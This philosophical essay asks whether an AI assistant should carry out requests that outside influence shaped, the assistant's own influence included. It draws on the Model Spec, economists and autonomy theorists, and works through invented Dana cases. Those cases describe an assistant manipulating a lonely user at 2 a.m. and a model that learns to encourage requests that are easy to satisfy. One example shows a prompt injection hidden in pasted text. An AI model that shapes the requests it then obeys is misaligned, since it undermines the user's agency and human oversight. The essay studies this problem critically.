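# When a request shaped by outside influence still has authority over an AI system

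## What it means for an AI to obey a request, and how requests get shaped

Most AI assistants act only when someone asks them to. A system's principal is the person or organization it acts for and whose instructions it is designed to follow. A system has a request-anchored design if it acts because a principal asked, and not to pursue a goal of its own. This design assumes that a request expresses the requester's own will, but the want behind it may have been produced by a friend's argument, an advertisement, a long habit or an offer made at a weak moment. Sometimes the influence came from the same assistant that then carries out the request. A shaped request is one with an identifiable influence of this kind behind it, and the shaper is whoever or whatever exerted that influence. Whether a shaped request still binds the assistant is a fairly new question for AI designers, but philosophers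 have studied closely related questions in theories of autonomy and manipulation, and courts have long had to decide when a gift or a will expresses what the giver really intended.

### Acting because someone asked

The researcher K. Eric Drexler made an early and detailed case for building very capable AI this way in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He argued for picturing advanced AI as a growing stock of services rather than a single agent with plans for the world. A service delivers a bounded result with bounded resources in a bounded time. Drexler's standard example is translation, where the task is over once the system has produced the text in another language. The system may need to know a great deal about chemistry, history and human motives to translate well, but that knowledge gives it nothing further to do when the translation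 is finished.

When the result is bounded, more effort eventually adds nothing. When resources and time are bounded, the system has no reason to gather money or computing power, or to protect itself over a long future. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued that agents with very different final goals would tend to seek survival and resources as means to those goals. Drexler answers that survival and resources are useful for goals of indefinite scope, and that pursuing them would only make a bounded service worse at its job.

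The bounds limit each task, and people supply the tasks. AI systems would also develop new services, but in response to human demand. In a 2018 talk on the same ideas, Drexler said that designers of a service can ask users what they want to do and then focus on the narrower problem of avoiding stupid damage along the way, whereas designers who imagine one all-powerful AI have to work out in advance what humanity values. For large decisions, the systems would present options with different trade-offs, and people would choose. Drexler expects those in charge to keep that choice, because a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options.

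Present-day assistants follow much the same pattern. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the models behind ChatGPT should behave, allows them to pursue only goals that their instructions entail. It excludes revenue for OpenAI, self-preservation and the enforcement of morality as goals. For longer tasks, the assistant and the user agree on a scope that sets the acceptable costs, the points at which the assistant must stop and ask, and a shutdown timer. In one example, a user wants flights and a hotel for a business trip to London, and before starting, the assistant proposes a budget of $4,000 and a limit of 24 hours. These terms are very close to Drexler's three bounds. The assistant may not go outside the scope without approval, even where doing so looks better for the user. OpenAI revised the document in August 2026, but the main changes listed in its *Model Release Notes* (2026)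 concern matters such as teenage users and false premises, and do not alter these rules.

The design has a political reason as well as a technical one. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one its models should pursue by themselves. If the company trained models to obey only the instructions it thought good for society, it would be settling moral questions for everyone who used them. Anthropic wants its Claude models to treat users as adults who can decide what is good for them. Claude must also weigh helpfulness against other values, so it is a less pure example of this design.

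All of this describes a target that models only partly meet. In OpenAI's own tests, compliance with the Model Spec rose from 72% for the older GPT-4o to 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. The training that first teaches a model to follow instructions is also much cruder than the documents. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) describes how developers collect requests x with demonstration answers y, then adjust the model to make log P(y | x), the log-probability of the answer given the request, as high as possible across the collection. This produces compliance, but the same objective can teach a model to draft a useful tutorial or a phishing email. The formula represents the request only as a string of words and has no term for how the person came to want what they asked for.

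The case for safety rests on human wants setting the direction, so it is only as good as those wants. Drexler's 2019 report warns of seductive and addictive services, and of AI systems that "please the people they harm", much as some foods stimulate appetite regardless of health. A service can respect all three bounds even if its user would have been better off not wanting it. As a partial remedy for advice, Drexler suggested optimising an adviser for how well things go if the client follows the advice, without counting whether the client follows it, so that the adviser isn't rewarded for pushing. But Drexler also expected competition for users to favour systems with perversely appealing messages.

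Better instruction-following does not solve the problem of shaped requests. Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) distinguishes an AI that does what someone instructs from one that does what they intend, and much engineering effort goes into closing the gap between the two. If a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes every file, it has followed the words but not the intention. With a shaped request, the words match the intention, and the doubt is about where the intention came from. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) lists other things an AI could align with, including informed preferences and interests, partly because the preferences people reveal in their choices may be misinformed or adaptive, meaning limited to what seems available.

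### The authority of a request

A request has authority over an AI system if the system has a reason to act because the principal asked, whether or not the act is the best one for the principal. The idea comes from ordinary life. In *Giving Practical Reasons*, Enoch (2011) imagines someone who has written a mediocre paper on a topic that doesn't interest a colleague. The colleague has no reason to read the draft until the writer asks them to.

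*The discretionary normativity of requests* (Lewis 2018) sorts commands, demands and requests by whether the speaker creates a new reason and whether that reason obliges the hearer. A command creates an obligation, while a demand insists on one that already exists. A request in Lewis's strict sense creates a reason that the hearer may decline to act on. Politeness can hide the difference. When a mechanic says "please" and asks her apprentice to change the oil on a bus, Lewis counts it as a command, because an apprentice who simply chose not to would be accountable for it. Much of what users type to an assistant is a command in this sense. OpenAI compares the assistant to a conscientious employee, who may push back but respects the user's final decision. In this report, "request" therefore covers instructions too. Whether software has reasons in the full philosophical sense matters little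 here, because a designer must still decide what the software treats as a reason.

People easily confuse a request's authority with its value as evidence of what would benefit the speaker. A request for salt shows that the speaker wants salt, and a helpful neighbour could act on that fact however they had learned it. Lewis describes a case designed so that the request adds no information. Sioned is standing for election and wants her friend Ffion to run the campaign. Ffion knows this, and Sioned knows that she knows, but Ffion has not offered because the job would take her away from her own work and family. When Sioned finally asks, her request seems to change what Ffion has reason to do, and it cannot do so by revealing a desire Ffion already knew about. Weltman (2023), in *What Makes Requests Normative?*, nevertheless defends the minority view that requests give reasons only by revealing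 information, and replies that asking nearly always reveals something, if only that the speaker cares enough to ask.

The difference between a request that has authority and one that is merely evidence of what would benefit the user matters when an AI system knows more than the user. Suppose an assistant has good reason to think that a cheaper product would serve just as well as the one the user asked it to buy. If the request is merely evidence, better evidence can replace it, but if it has authority, the assistant can mention the cheaper product and still has a reason to buy the one the user named. Mosse, in *How Requests Create Reasons*, contrasts requests with commands as the philosopher Joseph Raz understood them, where a command binds because obeying it helps the hearer act on reasons they already had. If users' authority over AI worked this way, it would shrink as the systems' judgement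 overtook their own. Mosse shares the common view that speakers can create reasons at will by making requests, and authority of that kind would not shrink.

Permission differs from a request because it removes an objection to an act without supplying a reason to do it. Someone who asks for the salt also consents to their neighbour passing it, but as Weltman points out, a person can consent without requesting, by saying that the neighbour may pass the salt if they feel like it. A user who stores a bank card with an assistant and sets a spending limit has permitted purchases up to that limit but has not requested any. Requests and permissions can also fail separately. If a request shaped by outside influence lacks authority, the assistant loses one reason to buy. If the influence has also invalidated the user's consent, buying wrongs the user, because it spends their money without their permission.

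Loss of authority is only one of several reasons to refuse a request. An assistant should refuse to help with a bomb, however calmly and independently the user decided to ask, because of what the request is for and the people it would hurt. A request shaped by outside influence may be harmless, and if it lacks authority, the reason is its origin. This distinction matters in practice because a rule against harm would rule out helping with the bomb but wouldn't address a harmless purchase that the user was influenced to request.

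An instruction's authority can be suspended or conditional. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user pastes in an article on productivity and asks for a summary, but the pasted text ends with an instruction to search the user's email for social security numbers and forward them to a stranger. The assistant writes the summary and points out the odd instruction, whose authority is suspended unless the user confirms it. The authority for the London booking is conditional because it applies only up to $4,000 and for 24 hours.

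OpenAI uses the word "authority" differently, to mean the rank of an instruction's source. The company's own fixed rules come first, then instructions from the developer who built the product, then those from the user. Quoted text and web pages have no authority by default. Rank depends on who gives an instruction, regardless of how they came to want it, which leads to an odd result. A web advertisement that reads "buy now" has no authority over the assistant, but if it persuades the user to type "buy it", that instruction has the full authority of a user.

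### Five influences

Five kinds of influence on what people want matter most here. *Information* adds a true fact, as when a shopper reads the sugar content on a yoghurt and asks for a different one. *Argument* offers reasons for a conclusion, as when a friend points out that someone saving for a house could sell the car they never drive. *Framing* presents the same facts differently, so an operation sounds better when described as having a 90% survival rate than a 10% death rate. *Habit formation* works by repetition, until a person orders the same coffee every morning without deciding to. *Exploiting biases* targets a predictable weakness in judgement, as when a countdown clock on a hotel website hurries visitors into booking.

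Real influences combine different ways of shaping a request. A streak reminder, which tells someone they have kept up an activity for twelve days in a row, is accurate information, but it also builds a habit and relies on people's dislike of losing what they have. An argument also frames its facts, because it has to present them in some order.

Outside influence does not by itself discredit a want. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) surveys fields in which institutions shape preferences on purpose, including public health, where anti-smoking campaigns try to undo wants that misinformation and addiction helped form. It also argues more broadly that no system that structures people's interactions is neutral. If so, an assistant that refused every shaped request would refuse nearly everything, so it has to distinguish influences that undermine a request's authority from those that don't.

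*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how chatbot use can disempower people, sets rules for classifying real conversations with chatbots. The rules distinguish between an AI working from values the user has already expressed and one introducing a value premise the user has not endorsed. They also flag replies that begin "Right now, you should", which combine urgency with a directive. Both tests apply to what the AI did before the user decided, and evidence about how a request was shaped has to come from that period.

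### The Dana cases

In each of the following five invented cases, Dana tells her assistant, "Buy me a year of the meditation app." She is an adult who can afford it, and the purchase affects nobody else. The cases differ only in what happened before she asked, and in all five the assistant shaped her request.

1. Information: the assistant had given her accurate prices and trial results.
2. Argument: it had argued that a yearly plan suits her stated goal.
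3. Framing: it had shown her the price only as a saving.
4. Habit formation: it had built a nightly habit in her with streak reminders.
5. Exploitation of biases: it had timed the offer for 2 a.m., after she wrote that she was lonely.

Dana sincerely wants the app in all five cases. Weltman discusses insincere requests, such as one from a person who is paid five dollars to ask for a book they do not care about, but Dana means what she says. Her instruction also breaks no rule against harm, so an assistant that looked only at the sentence would buy the app every time. The fact that Dana had the last word does not settle the matter either. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) argues that when an AI produces something for a user, keeping the final choice over whether to use it does not by itself establish control over the action it carries out.

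Some of what the assistant did would break existing rules. OpenAI commits to not letting its models be used for manipulation, though the definition of that term is disputed, and says it intends to optimise responses for the user's benefit, not for revenue. But a rule against exerting an influence does not settle what the assistant should do once the influence has worked, when Dana already wants the app and has asked for it.

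Few people would object to obeying in the information case, and many would hesitate over the offer at 2 a.m. The cases in between are harder. The argument began from Dana's own goal, though the assistant chose which argument to make. A price shown as a saving may be accurate. A nightly habit of meditation may be what she hoped to get from the app. Refusal also has a drawback, because an assistant that declines over its own earlier conduct takes a decision away from Dana for something she did not do. Instead of refusing, it could wait until morning, or state the full price and ask again. Which of these five identically worded requests should the assistant obey?

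## A sincere present request is enough

The simplest answer is that the assistant should obey all five. On this view, a request binds if the person means it, is competent to make it and has not taken it back, whatever happened earlier. Competence here means ordinary adult understanding. Dana has it because she knows what a year's subscription is and that her own money will pay for it. Rules against harm still apply, and the view also allows for mistakes. If the assistant had told Dana that the app was free, her words would not match what she meant to ask for, and it could not simply charge her card.

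If a sincere present request is enough, a later request overrides an earlier one. Suppose Dana wrote last month, "Never let me buy anything after midnight," and then asks for the app at 2 a.m. Her 2 a.m. request would be the one to follow. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec had a similar rule that a later message replaces an earlier one of the same rank if the two conflict. Some people would want the earlier instruction to hold because they wrote it at a calmer hour. Someone who thinks a present request is enough has to tell them to use a limit they can't lift just by asking, such as one at the bank.

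### Every want comes from somewhere

Dana did not invent meditation or the idea of paying for it by the year. One argument for the view is that if such outside causes disqualified her want, they would disqualify nearly everyone's. Two economists debated a version of this claim around 1960, and their exchange is still the best source for understanding how far it applies.

In *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of *The Affluent Society*, Galbraith (1958) argued against the belief that rich societies must keep raising production because people urgently want more goods. He held that an urgent want must be "original with" the person who has it and, above all, must not be created by the process that satisfies it. He imagined a man assailed every morning by demons that make him crave silk shirts one day and chamber pots the next. There would be every reason to help this man find the goods, however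 odd the source of his craving. But if he had cultivated the demons himself, and his efforts to satisfy them only stirred them up further, he might be better off with fewer demons.

Galbraith objected to production creating the wants it satisfies, not to wants having strange or even immoral origins. He compared such production to a squirrel running to keep up with a wheel that its own running turns. He thought production creates wants both because people copy what their neighbours buy and because producers advertise. A hungry man doesn't need an advertisement to tell him he needs food, so Galbraith took the success of advertising as a sign that the wants it works on are not very urgent.

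Hayek (1961), in *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"*, accepted that most wants come from outside influence but denied that this makes them unimportant. He wrote that innate wants are probably limited to food, shelter and sex, and that people learn the rest by seeing what others enjoy. Nobody wanted literature before it existed. Schools try to give children a taste for it, and even employ writers to help, so the suppliers create the demand. If being created by suppliers made a want unimportant, the want for novels and poetry would be unimportant.

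I think Hayek's example refutes the test of originality and shows that a want isn't discredited just because a supplier helped create it. The example is a weaker objection to the loop, because Galbraith formally concluded only that a society that produces more may be no better off, since it also creates more wants to satisfy. If he is right, economists shouldn't count every sale as a gain, but it doesn't follow that a shopkeeper should turn a customer away.

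Galbraith illustrated his argument with a humanitarian who raises money for hospital beds and refuses to notice that the town doctor is keeping them full by knocking over pedestrians with his car. Galbraith was mocking the humanitarian, but the pedestrians are still injured and someone ought to treat them. Similarly, one can accept everything Galbraith wrote and still obey Dana, but her purchase doesn't prove that the assistant did her any good.

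Hayek conceded that Galbraith's conclusions would have some validity if a producer could deliberately determine what consumers want. He denied that any producer could, because rivals compete for the same customers, and even a consumer under pressure from a single producer would soon feel the stronger pull of other people's example. The concession matters more now because a personal assistant could weaken both protections. Dana talks to it alone, and it may choose which offers she sees. This doesn't show that assistants can determine what people want, but Hayek's confidence came from the way markets work, and we can't assume that it applies to a private conversation.

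### Whether advertising takes the decision away

Even if causes in general are harmless, some might leave the person with no real decision to make. Two philosophers debated this in the 1980s, using advertising as their example.

Arrington (1982), in *Advertising and Behavior Control*, imagined seeing a hair dye commercial, suddenly wanting to be young again and rushing out to buy a bottle. The commercial caused the want, but he saw no reason to call it someone else's. He hadn't always liked Satie's music either, but he considered that taste his own once he acquired it. He argued that a want is foreign to a person when the person disowns it, as many kleptomaniacs disown the desire to steal. He accepted most of the wants advertising gave him, and cited as evidence that he often bought the same product again without regret.

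Arrington treated control separately. He held that one person controls another by intending the other to act in a certain way, bringing the act about through that intention, and intending to ensure that all the conditions necessary for the act are in place. Advertisers usually don't meet the last requirement because they rely on desires people already have, such as the desire for youth or adventure. Arrington conceded that advertising sometimes produces compulsion. If he bought a sports car knowing that his family would go hungry as a result, he would be a victim of television. But he denied that such cases are typical.

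Crisp's reply, *Persuasive advertising, autonomy, and the creation of desire* (1987), starts from a story that Arrington had also used. A cinema in New Jersey reportedly flashed advertisements for ice cream on the screen too briefly for anyone to notice, and sales jumped in the intermission. Nobody in such a case stops the customers from buying what they want, but in Crisp's view the advertiser has made the decision for them. He made the same objection to all persuasive advertising, by which he meant advertising that links a product to unconscious desires or repeats its name until people remember it. A notice of a clothes sale is different because the reader still judges the jacket by its colour, style and price.

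Crisp then used Arrington's own test to argue against him. Many people strongly want not to be manipulated without their knowledge and for no good reason, so they would disown any desire produced that way. Buying the product again proves little, because it may only show how well the advertising worked. Crisp also challenged Arrington's definition of control. He imagined an evil genius who uses electrodes to link a man's existing desire for power to dancing a jig. The genius did not create the desire for power, so on Arrington's definition he doesn't control the man, which is hard to believe.

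Crisp seems right about repeat purchases and the electrodes, but his verdict on persuasive advertising is probably too broad. In *Autonomy and Manipulation*, Aylsworth argues that it also condemns cases in which people accept, or would accept, the process that shaped their desires. Crisp himself excuses actors, whose audiences are happy to be manipulated.

Crisp thought the cinema customers would probably have gone on craving ice cream after learning the truth, while resenting what the management had done. Neither he nor Arrington pursued this point, though it is the most useful part of their exchange for the question of obedience. Suppose one of these customers, fully informed and still annoyed, asks for a cone. Crisp's argument shows that the management wronged this customer, but it doesn't obviously follow that the person at the counter should refuse to sell. Arrington's position supports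 the present-request view less than it first appears to, because his test depends on whether people accept their wants, which goes beyond what they request. A defender of the view does better to grant Crisp most of his case against the advertiser and deny that it settles what to do about the order.

### Prying and vetoes

Another argument is based on respect, since an adult who asks for something ordinary does not expect to explain how they came to want it. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for help with a business plan for a tobacco company. OpenAI approves of an answer that provides the plan, and counts it as a violation to first ask the user to justify the venture ethically. Asking where a want came from can be more insulting than asking whether it is ethical, because it suggests that the request is not really the person's own.

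Respect is a good reason for a stranger not to pry into why someone wants something. It is a weaker reason in the Dana cases, where the assistant doesn't need to pry because it was there and shaped the request itself. A salesman who has spent an evening using someone's loneliness to make a sale is in a poor position to say that respect forbids him to think about that loneliness.

A separate argument, about power, would hold even if nobody felt insulted. Every want has a history, so an AI that may refuse requests because of their history could refuse anything people ask of it. Someone would also have to decide which histories are acceptable, and in practice that would be the company that trains the model. The company could reject its users' requests for a rival's product because advertising had influenced them, and overlook the influence of its own advertising.

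One of OpenAI's reasons for its chain of command, which ranks instructions by source, is that it does not want to settle moral questions for everyone. OpenAI adds that greater intelligence would not remove the problem, because intelligence alone does not tell a model which trade-offs to make between values. A model also rarely knows a user's full situation. If that makes it a poor judge of what someone should do, it is probably a worse judge of how they came to want it, because most of that history happened outside the conversation.

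The worry about giving the assistant a veto is strongest if it has general permission to examine people's wants. It would have far less power under a narrow rule, such as having to wait until morning to complete a sale it had pushed at night, and almost none if it only asked Dana to confirm.

### Obedience that others can check

Obedience also has the practical advantage that outsiders can check it, because the request and the action that followed both leave a record. If Dana asked for a year of one app and the assistant bought two years of another, anybody can see the error. If the assistant refused on the grounds that her want had formed in the wrong way, an outsider would have to reconstruct her state of mind to know whether the refusal was right. OpenAI similarly wants people to be able to tell whether a surprising behaviour is a mistake or a policy.

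Several writers on AI safety go further and make obedience the goal of training. *Beren's essay on obedience and alignment* describes two camps, one that wants AI to carry out human instructions and do nothing else, and another that wants AI to have good values of its own. *Machines of Faithful Obedience* (2025), which belongs to the first camp, counts the technical problem as solved if AIs follow the words and intent of their instructions and report faithfully on what they did and why, whether or not they love humanity.

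The main attraction of an obedient system is that people can correct it. In Robert Wiblin's summary, Max Harms proposes training AI to defer to human control as its only objective, with no moral values. Without a competing goal such as making the world good, the system would have no reason to resist being switched off. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that a system pursuing its own long-term aims may do great damage if those aims are slightly wrong, whereas one that follows instructions in safe ways leaves more room for mistakes.

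*Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* proposes a system that does what its principal means and checks before acting. It learns what people tend to mean by what they say, but not what they want more generally. It doesn't aim to be helpful, because then it would have to decide what counts as help. In Dana's case, the system would check whether she meant the yearly plan, but not whether she ought to want it or why she does.

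These are good reasons to want AI systems to take instructions from people, but they barely address cases where the system influences those instructions. An assistant could pass every test of obedience, stop whenever someone told it to, and still steer what people told it to do. *Machines of Faithful Obedience* comes close to this problem in a passage on government. It warns that very obedient AI would remove the protection that disobedient employees have sometimes given the public, and asks for humans in the loop who are not mere "rubber stamps". A person whose requests all began as the assistant's suggestions could be a rubber stamp too, even if the assistant obeyed every one.

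OpenAI no longer states the position as plainly. It published a new Model Spec on 29 October 2026, and OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now need to understand human intentions and values as well as specific instructions. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the document keeps a chain of command and tells models to use past conversations and memories to understand what people intend. It also makes human agency, meaning people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, one of five core values. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice. A model now uses the history of a conversation to work out what a request means, but that is still different from using it to decide whether the request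 counts. However, an assistant that took Dana's agency seriously probably would not have timed its offer for 2 a.m.

### When the assistant made the want

The hardest objection is that a request-anchored assistant is meant to be safe because people decide what it does, but if it can produce the requests it then obeys, it can authorize its own actions. OpenAI's October 2025 rules gave the assistant's own messages no authority, but the assistant, like the web advertisement, could get around that by persuading the user. Under the present-request view, a request produced this way has the same authority as any other, because only what Dana says now counts.

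Defenders have a fairly good reply, which is that a rule can forbid the shaping while the AI system still obeys the request. Galbraith's town should stop the doctor and also treat the pedestrians. The company that designed the offer would then face the penalties, and Dana would not lose a purchase because of something done to her. OpenAI's commitment against manipulation is already a rule of this kind.

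But the comparison with the pedestrians fails in an important respect, because treating an injured person undoes some of the harm, while completing Dana's purchase may be what the shaping was meant to bring about. If the provider takes a share of the sale, it profits when the system obeys. Dana could also probably wait until tomorrow to start meditating, whereas an injured person can't wait for treatment. When a delay would do the person little harm and immediate obedience would reward the shaper, it is not clear why the prohibition shouldn't also cover the purchase.

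Enforcement is also a problem, because punishing forbidden shaping requires someone to find out how people's wants were formed, and this view was meant to avoid that inquiry. The inquiry is less troubling when a regulator or auditor conducts it afterwards, across thousands of conversations, than when an assistant does it to one person in the middle of a request, but it is no easier. Some shaping will also have no culprit. A company might reward its model for pleasing users and discover much later that the model had learned to encourage requests that were easy to satisfy. Nobody would have deliberately broken a rule against manipulation, and the assistant would have kept obeying those requests until the company discovered the problem.

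### What the assistant should do for Dana

On this view the assistant buys the app in all five cases. The information and argument cases raise no difficulty as long as the prices, trial results and reasons were honest. In the framing case, a defender can say that the assistant should have shown the full price earlier, and can allow it to state that price when it checks the order. In the habit case, any complaint about streak reminders should be directed at the people who designed them, and the assistant should still buy Dana's subscription.

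The 2 a.m. case has the same answer, though it is hardest to accept here. Dana's request is binding even though the assistant should never have made the offer and the provider may deserve a penalty. The assistant could wait only if she weren't competent to make the request, for example because she was drunk or too distressed to follow what she was agreeing to. Loneliness alone doesn't make an adult incompetent, and a defender of this view who counted it as incompetence would in effect be judging the request by how she came to want it.

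## The person must accept the want and how it was formed

Dana could ask for the app at 2 a.m. while wishing she didn't want it, perhaps because she sees it as one more thing she buys when she can't sleep. Her request would be sincere and she would be competent to make it, so if a sincere present request is enough, it binds. Many philosophers of autonomy, or self-government, would deny that it is enough, because they think people can act on a want that isn't their own. On the endorsement view, a want is a person's own if, on reflection, the person accepts having it and acting on it. The historical view also requires the want to have formed in an acceptable way.

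These views began as theories of free will, responsibility and autonomy. Using them to test requests requires the further premise that a request has authority only if the want behind it is the requester's own. Someone could accept the theories but reject this premise.

### Wanting to want something

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, Frankfurt (1971) distinguished first-order desires, which are desires to do or have something, from second-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires. A smoker who wants a cigarette and wishes the craving would go away has one of each. Frankfurt was most interested in second-order volitions, which are wishes for a particular desire to be the one that leads to action. A doctor who treats addicts might want to feel their craving out of curiosity, without wanting to act on it. That doctor has a second-order desire for the craving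 but no second-order volition for it to lead to action.

Frankfurt then compared three addicts who crave the same drug. The unwilling addict also wants to abstain, and wants that desire to win. When the craving wins, he can say that the force that moved him was not his own. A second addict, whom Frankfurt called a wanton, has no view about which of his desires should win. The willing addict is glad of his craving, and according to the teaching notes *Frankfurt's Theory*, he would do whatever was necessary to regain it if it faded. In Frankfurt's account, he takes the drug of his own free will, even though he couldn't have stopped, because he acts on the desire he wants to act on.

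Suppose a willing and an unwilling smoker each tell an assistant to add cigarettes to the weekly shopping. On the endorsement view, only the willing smoker's request has authority, though both men mean what they say. The assistant could still buy the unwilling smoker's cigarettes, because he has consented to the purchase.

### Approval that came from the same source

Frankfurt's test depends only on what the person now approves of. Someone who wanted Dana to buy the app could therefore influence her approval as well as her desire, perhaps by telling her for weeks that people like her can't relax without help. Gerald Dworkin, who developed a similar two-level theory, added a requirement of procedural independence, which means that the person's reflection must also be free of manipulation, deception and other influences that undermine it.

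This requirement concerns how people reflect and leaves open what they decide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) contrasts it with substantive independence, which would also rule out some choices because of their content, such as choosing to live under another person's command. Dworkin thought an autonomous person could be a tyrant or a slave. On his view, a user who thinks it over and then tells an assistant to choose all her meals from now on can be as autonomous as one who plans her own.

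Procedural independence is hard to do without, but it needs an account of which influences undermine reflection. It would be circular to define them as the ones that give people wants that aren't their own.

It also isn't obvious why a second-order desire, which is still only a desire, should settle which of the others are really the person's. If it does so because the person approves of it too, that approval is a third-order desire, which needs approval in turn, and the series never ends. Frankfurt first replied that people can end it by committing themselves decisively to a desire, so that no further question arises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy* describes his later answer, that it is enough for a person to be satisfied with a motive, meaning that they feel no restlessness about it or resistance to it.

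These replies may stop the regress, but they don't help with tainted approval, because a skilful manipulator would try to leave the victim committed and free of restlessness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, Dworkin eventually dropped his requirement that people identify with their desires and required, among other things, the capacity to ask whether they do. A manipulator could leave that capacity intact as well.

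### Ann and Beth

Alfred Mele's best-known example is an extreme case of tainted approval. Matheson (2018) retells it in *The Threat from Manipulation Arguments*. Ann is a philosopher who works tirelessly at her teaching and research. Beth is equally talented but enjoys other things more, and does only as much work as she must. Their dean wants more work from Beth. Psychologists identify the values that drive Ann, and neuroscientists implant the same values in Beth and erase any competing ones. Beth becomes as industrious as Ann, and when she reflects critically on her new way of life, she fully supports it.

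Beth now meets Frankfurt's conditions as well as Ann does, but it is hard to believe that her devotion to work is equally her own. Frankfurt accepted this consequence. *Moral Responsibility* (Mele, 2025) quotes him as saying that when a person is wholeheartedly behind what he wants, "it really does not matter how he got that way" for his responsibility, as long as the desire fits with the rest of his mind.

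Frankfurt's position is more plausible than Beth's story suggests. In *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*, De Marco and Cyr report a defence of it that uses the examples of new parents and religious converts, whose values can change radically without their foreseeing or controlling the change. Few people would say that a new father's concern for his daughter isn't really his. *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation, and Blame* also argues that how people acquired their values is largely irrelevant to their responsibility, while granting that the manipulators in these stories clearly wrong their victims. Perhaps readers react to that wrong and mistake it for a defect in Beth's wants. But Mele expects that most readers who don't hold Beth responsible would judge her the same way if a brain tumour had changed her, in which case nobody would have wronged her.

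Whether Beth is responsible for what she does is a different question from whether an assistant should do what she asks. Suppose a year later she tells her assistant to schedule extra office hours for her students. Refusing wouldn't serve her old values, which are gone, and it would frustrate the only values she has. Someone could be certain that the dean robbed Beth of her former life and still think the assistant should schedule the hours.

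Dana's position is different because the 2 a.m. offer didn't change the rest of her character. She still has her usual opinions about money and sleep, and waiting until morning would let her consult them. A bad history therefore seems to count most against a request when the person still has other values to judge it by. Uncomfortably, this means that this reason for refusing gets weaker as the manipulation gets more thorough.

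### What an acceptable history requires

Those who think that Beth's wants are not her own need to explain what was wrong with how she got them. Christman (1991), in *Autonomy and Personal History*, agreed with Hayek that nobody's wants come from nowhere, and tried to state which histories are acceptable. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes the result, which has three conditions:

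1. The person didn't resist the want as it developed, despite paying attention to the process, or wouldn't have resisted if they had paid attention.
2. Nothing that inhibits self-reflection accounts for this lack of resistance.
3. The person's reflection is at least minimally rational and free of self-deception.

The no-resistance condition concerns how a want was formed rather than the want itself. Dana can meet it without having watched her want develop, as long as she wouldn't have objected if she had. The condition about inhibited reflection deals with cases such as hypnosis, where people don't resist because they are unable to. For the rationality condition, Christman required only that people's beliefs not obviously contradict each other and that their preferences not run in a circle, as when someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea.

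Together these conditions avoid the regress because they don't require approval from a higher level. They also seem to give the expected result for Beth. Before the change she liked her easy life, so she would presumably have resisted if she had known what the neuroscientists were doing.

Christman (1993), in *Defending Historical Autonomy*, admitted that problems remained. What someone would have done can depend on irrelevant accidents; for example, Dana might have objected to the late offer only because she had a headache. People can also judge a want and its origin differently. Christman's example is someone who loves playing the piano but hates how a crotchety old teacher taught them. If they resisted the lessons as a child, the no-resistance condition implies that their love of the piano isn't their own, which is absurd. Crisp's cinema customer, who resents the hidden advertisement but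 still wants the ice cream, may be in a similar position.

Christman later replaced the test. In the new version, as Weimer (2009) describes it in *Beyond History*, a want is autonomous only if the person wouldn't feel alienated from it after sustained reflection on the want and how it arose. The pianist, who failed the original test, passes this one because thinking about the old teacher doesn't spoil the music. But Weimer objects that people answer with the minds they now have, so the test won't easily distinguish Ann from Beth. If Beth learned about the dean's scheme, she might well be grateful for it and so pass the new test, though she failed the original.

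An assistant could apply the revised test far more easily, since it can tell Dana how her want arose and ask whether she still has it. Experiments are needed to show whether people reconsider a choice when they learn what shaped it.

### Bypassing a person's control

Mele explains what happened to Beth in terms of control. People ordinarily have some control over their mental lives because they can assess and revise their values and come to accept new ones through informed reflection. The neuroscientists bypassed these capacities. As Weimer sets out the theory, though, bypassing makes a value inauthentic only if it also leaves the person practically unable to shed that value, meaning they are stuck with it and can't bring about the conditions that would free them. Mele also makes an exception for people who arrange the bypassing themselves, so someone who hires a hypnotist to cure a fear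 of flying can count the new calm as their own.

Dana could probably talk herself out of wanting a meditation app by lunchtime. If so, her want passes Mele's test even if the 2 a.m. offer bypassed her judgement completely, because the test rules out only wants that a person is unable to shed. Mele's main examples are values that shape a whole life, whereas Dana can place an order in seconds and still have the subscription long after she has lost interest. But his definition applies to a stretch of time, and the choice of stretch matters here. Dana could probably shed the want over a day, but perhaps not in the minute between the offer and the order. By waiting, an assistant would give her the time she needs to shed it.

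A want can also begin well and go wrong later. Mele imagines Alice, an addiction specialist who, after careful thought, makes herself addicted to heroin to study the experience. She later concludes that the experiment is too dangerous, but by then she can't get rid of the craving. Her desire no longer represents her, despite its good history, so the historical view also needs a condition about the present. Dana's careful choice to have streak reminders in January doesn't prove that she still accepts their effect on her in June.

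### Childhood and unexamined wants

On a strict historical test, nobody would have any wants of their own, because children pick up their first tastes and loyalties before they can reflect on them, and later wants grow out of these. Being very young arguably inhibits self-reflection, so Christman's conditions, read literally, could disqualify a lifelong love of football that began at age four.

Mele's solution, in a 2025 paper on moral responsibility, is to require only that people lack a certain kind of past, such as one in which manipulators suddenly replaced their long-standing values without their consent. People don't need to have chosen their values, and an ordinary upbringing meets the requirement. Manipulated children are harder to classify. Mele imagines Mickey, a kind little boy who wakes up with the values of a little rascal and gleefully does something nasty. The philosopher Michael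 McKenna thinks it makes no difference how a young child came by such values, because a child's first values are a matter of luck anyway. Mele is inclined to excuse Mickey, partly because the boy had already begun to shape his old values by learning from his earlier actions.

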